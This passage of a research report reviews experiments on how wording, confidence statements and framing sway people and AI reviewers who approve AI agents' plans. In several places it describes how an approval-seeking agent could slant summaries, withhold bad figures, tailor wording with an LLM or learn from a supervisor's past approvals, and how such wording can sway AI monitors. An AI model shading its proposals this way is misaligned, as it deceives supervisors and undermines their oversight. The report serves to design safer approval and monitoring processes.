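*Spin Doctors* also tested a rule requiring senders to give the exact number or say nothing. The less sophisticated receivers made smaller mistakes under this rule, but senders disclosed something only 52% of the time, down from 75%, and receivers were also too optimistic about silence. The improvement across all receivers was significant only after Deversi and colleagues excluded senders who hadn't played as the theory predicts. An organisation that wants exact figures from an agent should therefore make them compulsory, so that the agent can't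 leave out a bad number.

### How far people correct for silence

Montero and Sheth (*Naivety about hidden information*, 2019) looked for conditions that might make receivers more suspicious. Each sender had a number from 1 to 5 and could only reveal or withhold it. In the neutral version, senders revealed 90% of fives but 27% of twos, so withholding was a strong sign of a low number.

In a second version, receivers could spend up to a minute discussing the message with a partner before guessing. A third used restaurant hygiene ratings, which the British students taking part would have seen on real doors. A receiver who learned nothing from silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. The last column shows how much of the distance from 3 to the true average people covered:

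| Version | Average hidden number | Average guess | Share of the correction made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.96 | 2.26 | 71% |
| Discussion with a partner | 1.96 | 2.23 | 74% |
| Hygiene ratings | 1.82 | 2.19 | 69% |

The same calculation for the vague ranges in Munich gives about 68%. People in these games corrected for the sender's interest, but only by about two thirds to three quarters of the right amount.

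Neither discussion nor a familiar setting made a significant difference. The test of discussion was weak, because receivers sent messages in only 44% of rounds. Montero and Sheth gave receivers no feedback, whereas Deversi and colleagues showed them the true number after every round and found that they became more sophisticated. A supervisor gets this kind of feedback only from plans that she approves and then follows up on.

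### When suspicion leads to bad news

People are also less suspicious of a message when the truth is likely to be unwelcome. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) ran a disclosure game with 464 people in Berlin, in which senders gave receivers messages about a hidden number. The number was either the receiver's own rank among five people on an intelligence test, with 1 as the best, or a rank with no particular meaning. Senders didn't know what the number stood for, so they had no reason to word their messages differently for the two groups.

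When senders gained from making the rank look good, a suspicious receiver should have read "between 1 and 3" as 3. Receivers were less likely to reason this way about their own intelligence than about a meaningless rank, and less likely still when the suspicious answer put them near the bottom. When senders gained from making the rank look bad, the suspicious answer was flattering, but receivers were no more suspicious than usual. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers may already have been reasoning about the sender as well as they could.

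This result should worry an organisation whose supervisors want their projects to succeed. Suppose a supervisor has spent months arguing for a migration, and the agent writes that it will take "between two and ten hours". If she reads this as ten hours, she has to admit that the migration may be a worse idea than she told everyone. A colleague with no stake in the project would find it easier to assume ten hours.

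### Noticing the interest and estimating the slant

To discount a proposer's wording correctly, an approver has to notice that the proposer has an interest, then estimate how much that interest has slanted the description.

Whether listeners think a speaker is arguing a case can change how they interpret the same message. According to *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), a listener who expects a speaker to make the strongest possible case should treat a weak argument as a sign that there is no better one. Similarly, if a reference for James praises only his handwriting, an employer may conclude that there is nothing better to say about him. A listener who doesn't think the speaker is arguing a case is more likely to take weak evidence at face value. So if an agent's only argument for a new database is that the table names will be tidier, a supervisor who sees the agent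 as a neutral assistant may count this as a small point in favour, while one who sees the agent as an advocate may count it against the proposal.

The second step was easy in the cup game because the players' interests were completely opposed, so the guesser could ignore the wording. A supervisor and an agent usually share some goals, such as keeping the records safe, so ignoring everything the agent writes would waste useful information.

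How much the supervisor should discount "saves" depends on how often the agent also uses it for its worse plans. Suppose half of the agent's plans are better than usual, and it always uses "saves" for those. If it also uses the word for a tenth of the others, a plan described that way has a 91% chance of being better than usual. If it uses the word for nine tenths of them, the chance is only 53%. The supervisor can't tell which case is closer to the truth just from knowing that the agent gains from approval. If she discounts the word too much, she could refuse good plans from an agent that describes them fairly.

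Both steps are likely to be harder when the proposer is an AI agent. Someone buying from a salesperson on commission can easily see the conflict of interest. An agent earns no commission and may sound impartial, but its developers may have trained it on plans that people approved, or its operator may charge for every completed task. Neither fact appears in an approval request. Some supervisors may also already trust an AI system more than a person.

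People normally rely on experience to estimate the slant in a description. For example, they have dealt with enough estate agents to know roughly how small a "compact" flat is. An AI agent's habits can change with a software update, and it can describe the same plan differently to each supervisor, so last year's experience or a colleague's advice may not apply. The senders in all the games above were people, so it is unknown how much worse supervisors would do with an AI agent.

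### Using a model to search for persuasive wording

A human proposer might try two or three versions of a sentence. A language model can try hundreds, and can use a simulated reader to choose between them. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, built such a system with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the best ones. It repeats this cycle:

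1. The model writes a description.
2. It estimates what a particular reader would believe after reading the description.
3. Ordinary software calculates how much the sender would gain from those beliefs.
4. The model scores the description for accuracy, and a low score reduces the sender's calculated gain.
5. The model uses the results to write a new version.

In one test, the sender was an invented estate agent called Jeremy, who wanted buyers to choose expensive houses. One buyer, Henry, loved the outdoors and disliked family neighbourhoods with strict homeowners' associations. The winning description for Henry mentioned Jeremy's hiking but left out his wife, his three children and his active membership of a homeowners' association. Another buyer, Lilly, had children and a dog, and the description for her presented Jeremy as a fellow dog owner who helped families.

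The system calculated that the new wording would raise Jeremy's expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.40 with Henry and from 0.33 to 0.42 with Lilly. The highest possible payoffs were 0.41 with Henry and 0.46 with Lilly. The calculation assumes that buyers react as the model predicted.

Dütting and colleagues tested those predictions with 50 Americans, who read about a buyer and a version of Jeremy's description. The participants estimated the probabilities the buyer would assign to Jeremy's houses being good or bad and cheap or expensive. Their answers moved in the same direction as the model's but by less, and varied more from person to person. For example, both the participants and the model predicted that Henry would expect more good, cheap houses and fewer bad, expensive ones after reading the new description.

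The participants were estimating an imaginary buyer's beliefs, not reporting their own or buying anything. Dütting and colleagues also didn't compare people who knew a program had searched for the wording with people who didn't, so the test can't show whether knowing this would have helped.

It also does not measure a framing effect in the strict sense, because the descriptions contained different facts. Some of those facts were doubtful. In Henry's version, Jeremy specialised in homes for outdoor enthusiasts, and in Lilly's, he had spent eight years finding families homes in the suburbs. His original profile mentioned neither speciality, so the accuracy score did not prevent flattering additions.

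An agent that sends many approval requests could learn from its supervisor's past answers, so it might not need a simulated reader. If she approved more plans when the summary began with the time saved, the agent could begin every summary that way. A standard form that fixes the order and requires exact figures for both benefits and losses would leave the agent much less wording to adjust.

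## How people respond to AI plans and to the confidence shown with them

The 93% acceptance figure for Claude Code prompts covers good and bad requests together. A few experiments avoid this problem because participants judge AI-written plans that the researchers have already checked.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks and a step-by-step plan for each. The plans came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now far out of date. Three were correct and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and an agent then carried it out in a simulation. These are the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution:

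| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Another 64 people could intervene during execution but couldn't edit the plans. Across both groups, participants trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, about 87% of the time.

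Trusting the currency plan was the clearest mistake. Participants had learned in a tutorial that the agent could take only one action per step, but the plan put two transactions in one step, so one of them never happened. Trusting the credit card plan is easier to defend, because the agent usually got the right result anyway. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. A supervisor who approves a good plan therefore still needs to check how the agent carries it out.

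Letting people edit the plans didn't help much. Of the 121 participants who could edit them, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to only 10–13%, and lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. Participants who could edit were also no better at telling which plans to trust. Checking each action during execution helped more with the trip to Japan, raising the success rate from 6% to 23%.

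Those participants reported trust but couldn't refuse a plan. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the plans from GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, were wrong. People made the right decision 76% of the time without an explanation and 88% of the time with one. But the researchers wrote the explanations, and people read them before deciding. The explanations stated whether the plan was correct and, if it wasn't, what was wrong with it. An agent that could identify those faults would have had no reason to propose the plan.

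The explanations had no detectable effect on trust in the planner. In another version, participants could pick a step and have GPT-4o rewrite the plan from there. They then made the right decision 69% of the time, although their trust rose slightly. Neither change was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may check a plan less carefully after having a chance to revise it.

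### Describing an AI as 80% correct or 20% wrong

Neither experiment varied the frame. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* *of AI bias*, did so with 175 students who classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease. Before starting, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. The AI then gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples, all of the same type. These are the error rates on samples of that type:

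| What participants read | With the AI's wrong advice | Later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The two frames didn't differ significantly, so the results don't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising errors protects people more than emphasising accuracy does. The observed gap between the frames was 7 points, but given the spread of the results, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 19 points in the expected one. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the trials with advice. On samples where the advice was right, participants' accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

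Two earlier experiments that Vicente and Matute cite also had conflicting results. Lacson and colleagues found that people used an automated aid differently when it was described as "80% correct" rather than "20% incorrect". Kim and Song found no difference between "80% accuracy" and "a 20% error rate", although people trusted the AI less when they saw either figure than when they saw none.

All three experiments framed the AI's general reliability. No published experiment seems to have presented a single AI-written plan in equivalent gain and loss versions and compared approval rates. The closest experiments, in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, framed the participants' own pay. People preferred human help to AI help when they earned money for good performance, even if the AI had done better at the task, but delegated to both about equally when they lost money for poor performance. This could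 affect a supervisor whose bonus depends on avoiding outages, but the experiments tested incentives like hers, not the agent's wording.

### Framing and calibration

In the tissue experiment, the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time, so "20% wrong" and "80% correct" were both off by 3.3 percentage points. This inaccuracy in the stated figures is a matter of calibration, which is separate from the framing question of whether people respond differently to the two statements.

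A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results. Of the recommendations an agent marks as 80% confident, about 80% should turn out to be right. Suppose an agent describes 100 scripts as "90% likely to succeed" to one supervisor and "10% likely to fail" to another. There are four possible results:

| | 90 scripts succeed | 70 scripts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both supervisors approve the same scripts | No problem | Poor calibration |
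| They approve different scripts because of the wording | Framing effect | Framing effect and poor calibration |

Framing effects and poor calibration need different remedies. Stating the chances of both success and failure might reduce a framing effect, but "90% likely to succeed and 10% likely to fail" is still wrong if 30% of the scripts fail. Correcting the estimate to 70% and 30% would fix the calibration, but a supervisor might still respond differently to "70% likely to succeed" than to "30% likely to fail".

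To measure calibration, researchers group recommendations by stated confidence and compare each group with its results. Suppose the agent marks 50 scripts as 90% confident, of which 35 work, and 50 as 60% confident, of which 30 work:

```
calibration error = sum over groups of
                    (share of scripts) × |stated confidence − share that worked|

                  = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60|
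                  = 0.10
```

To be useful, the scores need to discriminate as well as have a low calibration error. Scores discriminate when scripts that work tend to have higher scores than scripts that fail. If an agent marks every script as 80% confident and 80% of them work, its calibration error is zero, but the supervisor can't tell from the scores which scripts to refuse.

### Scores, hedges, ranges and abstentions

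An agent can express doubt in several ways, and each leaves the supervisor with a different question:

| Form | Example | What the supervisor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "90% likely to restore the records" | Whether 90% is accurate |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm fairly sure this will restore the records" | What number "fairly sure" stands for |
| Range | "This will restore 150 to 250 records" | How often the result falls outside the range |
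| Abstention | "I have no recommendation" | Whether the agent lacks evidence or thinks the options are equal |

Older research suggests that calibrated confidence scores help mainly by keeping people from rejecting good advice. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people trusted an AI's accuracy more when its scores were well calibrated than when they were too high or too low. The three groups differed in how often they wrongly rejected advice, but not detectably in how often they wrongly accepted it.

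Most conversations with a language model include no confidence score, so people have to judge its confidence from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants saw the model's explanations but not its internal probabilities. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the internal probability was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. People's ratings were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models tested are now old, and current ones may write more informative explanations.

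Hedges strongly affected how confident people were in an answer. Confidence was lowest when the answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent could therefore make a weak plan seem safer just by writing more about it.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at recognising wrong answers. Their own answers were no more accurate, though, probably because they didn't know enough to find better ones. An honest "I'm not sure" could be more useful to a supervisor, because she can refuse the plan or ask for a test without having to think of a better plan herself.

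A warmer tone can increase acceptance of good and bad advice alike. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an AI always recommended the option that the participant hadn't chosen, so its advice was wrong whenever the participant had been right. Presenting the AI as more socially understanding raised the share of people who switched:

| | Neutral presentation | Warmer presentation |
|---|---|---|
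| Followed wrong advice | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Followed right advice | 26.3% | 39.4% |

About 64% of first answers were right. At that proportion, the AI's advice would leave people with about 6 fewer correct answers per 100 under either presentation. The results are similar because the extra switches to right answers and the extra switches to wrong ones nearly cancel out.

There is less evidence on ranges, and none of these experiments separately measured how a range changes acceptance of right advice and of wrong advice. *Missing Pieces* (2024) compared single estimates with ranges in a tool for gig drivers. An estimated 63% of drivers who thought the tool's estimates had been accurate kept or increased their planned use of it, compared with 41% of the others. That could reward an agent for giving ranges too wide to be useful, since an estimate like "restores between 0 and 600 records" will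 always turn out to be true.

### When the AI declines to advise

In October 2026, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, reported an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group got AI advice on all of them. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it then gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two, where the researchers measured how many people switched to the recommended option:

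| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups, but the drop among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When the AI always advised, their acceptance of advice after a poor first choice fell from 57% to 41% during the session. When it sometimes abstained, their acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. They also found the advice less tiring, but Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

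The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether abstention would also make experts accept more wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random. If a real agent withheld its weakest recommendations, the rest would be more reliable, and supervisors would have good reason to accept more of them.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An approver can abstain too, by admitting that she doesn't know enough to decide. In July 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reported five experiments with 3,132 people on whether AI advice makes this less likely. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers had picked questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the second study, with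 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining:

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, with payment | AI available, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

People with access to the AI almost stopped declining to answer, even when a wrong answer cost them money. Their confidence rose while their accuracy fell, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Payment made them consult the AI less often and answer more accurately. In the other studies, people declined to answer 32% to 44% of the time without AI and 1% to 8% of the time with it, including when the advice appeared automatically.

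These results don't cover cases where the AI is usually right, when answering more questions would be sensible. Film trivia also gives people little to check the advice against. A supervisor who knows the database can check a plan more easily, but a fluent plan might still make her less likely to write "I can't tell whether this is safe" and ask for a test.

People who have formed their own judgment can be hard to persuade. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. When people disagreed with an AI, they rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time. The AI was right in about three fifths of these disagreements, so people who kept their own answer were often wrong.

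Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case independently, with a second person deciding the cases where they disagree, without seeing the AI's advice. In their calculations, this was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

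The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the procedure's overall advantage would disappear if an error made when the AI is wrong did about three times as much harm as an error made when it is right. Approving a script that destroys customer records could easily do more than three times as much harm as refusing a good script, so a supervisor of risky repairs might do better to keep her own veto.

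## When AI models that give advice are swayed by wording

Before a supervisor reads an agent's proposal, another AI model may summarise it for her, rate its risk or recommend an answer. If the proposal's wording sways that model, the wording can influence the supervisor even if she never reads the proposal itself. If she reads both the proposal and the recommendation, she may count them as two separate reasons to approve, even though the recommendation partly repeats the proposal.

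Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether models pass on "spin", meaning wording that oversells the results of a medical trial. They took 30 abstracts that made a cancer treatment sound good even though the trial had found no significant benefit, along with a version of each from which earlier researchers had removed the spin. Twenty-two models rated how likely the treatment was to help patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised the ratings by 3.4 points on average, compared with 0.7 points among human experts in the earlier research. The models also carried spin over when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models that rated these summaries scored the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original had contained spin.

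Those models are now old. Spin also adds and omits facts, so this is not a framing effect in the strict sense. When asked whether the abstracts contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly, but its ratings still shifted more than the experts' did. Asking the models to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply cut the average shift to 1.1 points.

A summary can also change the frame. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* that summaries by four small or older models differed in sentiment from the source about 22% of the time. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so summarising sometimes weakens a favourable frame. But Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 27 models in *Frame In, Frame Out* and found that the models' news summaries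 often contained more framing than summaries by people.

### The same probability with different advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested equivalent wording directly. They built 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that there won't be one. Other versions used success rates of 20%, 40% and 80%. They gave each version separately to seven models, which answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

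The two wordings got different answers in 32.4% of 6,644 matched groups, where a group is one model's answers to one scenario at one probability. Only 0.63% of groups switched between yes and no:

| Answer to the gain version | Answer to the loss version | Groups | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| Other changes to or from "uncertain" | | 129 | 1.9% |
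| Yes to no, or no to yes | | 42 | 0.6% |
| Same answer to both | | 4,491 | 67.6% |

When the answers differed, the answer to the loss wording was usually one step closer to refusal. This could matter a lot if a company approves every plan its model answers with "yes", rejects every "no" and sends the uncertain ones to a supervisor. At the rates in the table, the company would approve about one plan in ten without review if the proposer used gain wording, but send it to the supervisor if the proposer used loss wording. It would send another two in ten to the supervisor with gain wording, but reject them without review with loss wording.

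Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, two runs of the same prompt gave different answers 7% of the time, while a gain prompt and a loss prompt gave different answers 34% of the time.

A test that records only final choices can miss the influence of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use, on a choice between a certain option and a gamble. Jev chose the certain option 100% of the time in the gain frame and 97% in the loss frame, so its choices showed almost no framing effect. But the loss frame raised the probability Jev assigned to choosing the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the scenario, the loss frame lowered that probability by 11 points.

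Some of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found may be reasonable. Someone who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than someone who asks about a 60% chance of success, and an adviser could take that into account. The scenarios also don't specify how bad failure would be, so "uncertain" is often a sensible answer to either version. The changes are harder to defend when an agent trained to win approvals chose the wording, because the wording is then weak evidence of what the supervisor wants.

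The supervisor's question can also affect the advice she gets. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) reports that models' medical answers changed with how the patient's question was framed, even when the models had the same trial evidence. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, three models gave advice on 67 patients with brain aneurysms. None of the models hedged when the case was written in the third person. When an anxious patient described it in the first person, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases. More caution might be appropriate there, since the context had changed.

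### Restating probabilities in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues greatly reduced the differences by rewriting the probability before the model saw it, which they call probability canonicalization. For a database script, it would work like this:

1. Find the stated probability and the outcome it refers to, such as "a 10% chance that the script won't restore the records".
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the probability of the opposite outcome, here 90%.
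3. Write both in one sentence with a fixed order and fixed wording: "The probability that the script restores the records is 90%; the probability that it doesn't is 10%."
4. Put this sentence in place of the original one, leave the rest of the request unchanged, and ask the model for its recommendation.

A proposal that began with "a 90% chance that the script will restore the records" would end up with the same sentence. In tests with three models and 32 scenarios, this cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

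That is about as low as it could go, because both versions had become the same prompt and models give different answers to the same prompt about 7% of the time anyway. The result shows that software can remove the difference in wording before it reaches the models, not that the models became less sensitive to it. Telling the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities, however they were phrased, was a harder test, and it reduced the changes only to 22.8%.

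The method also doesn't measure whether the advice is good. A model that approved every plan would be consistent, and a poorly calibrated estimate stays poorly calibrated after the rewrite. It can't correct for selective emphasis either. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the facts of moral, medical and legal decisions the same but stressed different values, time horizons or vivid details. This changed an average of 28.6% of three small models' decisions, though ordinary paraphrasing changed about 18%. Simple instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem.

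Another approach is to withhold the proposer's description. The automatic permission checker that Anthropic built for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's prose, partly so that the agent's framing is less likely to influence the decision.

### More information before choosing

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether a model relies less on wording when it can read more about the options. Their scenarios resemble the 1981 disease problem. Each puts 600 people, 600 pieces of equipment, 600 hectares of forest or $600,000 at risk. One option is sure to keep a third of the total, and the other is a gamble that keeps all or none. Depending on the condition, a model got no further information before choosing or could open up to two, three or four of seven cards on subjects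 such as cost, timing and the worst case.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the certain option in the gain frame than in the loss frame:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
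| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 cases. But most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. In the disease scenario, for example, the gamble's effect was delayed by two weeks and its side effects were unknown. The models already chose the certain option nearly every time in the gain frame, so these extra reasons would narrow the gap even if the models were just as sensitive to wording. The cards also described outcomes both as saved and as lost, which could have reduced the framing effect, as complete descriptions do for people. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

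With no cards, the gap also differed between the original scenarios and two paraphrases of them, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, in which 400 people "will die". The models may have learned a response to the well-known disease problem or reacted to the mention of death.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who decided for themselves how many cards to open:

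| Cards opened | Chose the certain option, gain frame | Chose the certain option, loss frame | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 points (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 points (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 points (−6 to 17) |

The design can't show whether reading more protected the students from framing, because students who opened more cards may have been more careful to begin with. Every student also answered the two gain scenarios first, about a disease and a reserve fund, and then the two loss scenarios, about a storm and a wildfire. The difference in the first row could therefore come from the topics or from fatigue. Students did open fewer cards later on, opening at most one in 54% of loss decisions compared with 28% of gain decisions. To test whether the cards helped, researchers would have to assign the number of cards at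 random and show each topic in both frames.

### Are reasoning models immune?

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, seem to contradict part of this. They compared 20 models and concluded that conversational models are sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models, which they link to training in mathematical reasoning, are not. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of their reasoning models, gave different recommendations in 33% of the groups that Zhang and colleagues tested.

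The two studies use "framing" for different things. The loss versions in Ge and colleagues' experiment don't redescribe the same outcomes. They turn winnings into losses. One problem offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and its loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. The measure of consistency gives a high score to anyone who switches options:

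```
consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

p = share of answers choosing the gamble
```

For this problem, three ways of choosing would get these scores:

| Way of choosing | When winning | When losing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best average result | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory (1992 parameters) | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always picks the certain option | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |

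The reasoning models mostly matched the first row, where switching is correct because the payoffs have changed. But a person who avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, the usual pattern in framing experiments, would also get a perfect score. That may be why the 360 people in the study scored closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones. The result therefore shows that reasoning models are good at working out average payoffs, but not that they are unaffected when the same outcomes are reworded.

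The studies also differ in whether a calculation can settle the answer:

| Study | What changed between versions | Does the average result favour one option? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Winnings became losses | Yes | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, two DeepSeek models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13 open models or training checkpoints |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wording of one probability | Can't tell, because the outcomes have no stated value | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B |
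| Chandramouli and Gernand | Wording of the outcomes | No in two scenarios, and unclear in the two that give a range of probabilities | The six in the earlier table, all answering without a reasoning step |

Reasoning probably helps most when there is something to calculate or a rule to apply. Consistent with this, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories did not significantly change how two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, decided cases that called for applying rules. Many plans that reach a supervisor are less clear-cut, because nobody has put a number on the value of 200 customer records or a day of downtime. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, so the large gaps they found don't show how such models respond to reworded outcomes.

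None of the three studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and among the models tested, newer ones were not always more consistent. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33% of groups and the older GPT-4.1-mini in 29%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 23%. An organisation that uses a model to review plans would therefore have to test that model on its own prompts. The organisation could submit each costly plan in both wordings and send the supervisor any plan that gets two different answers, though a few answers would differ by chance.
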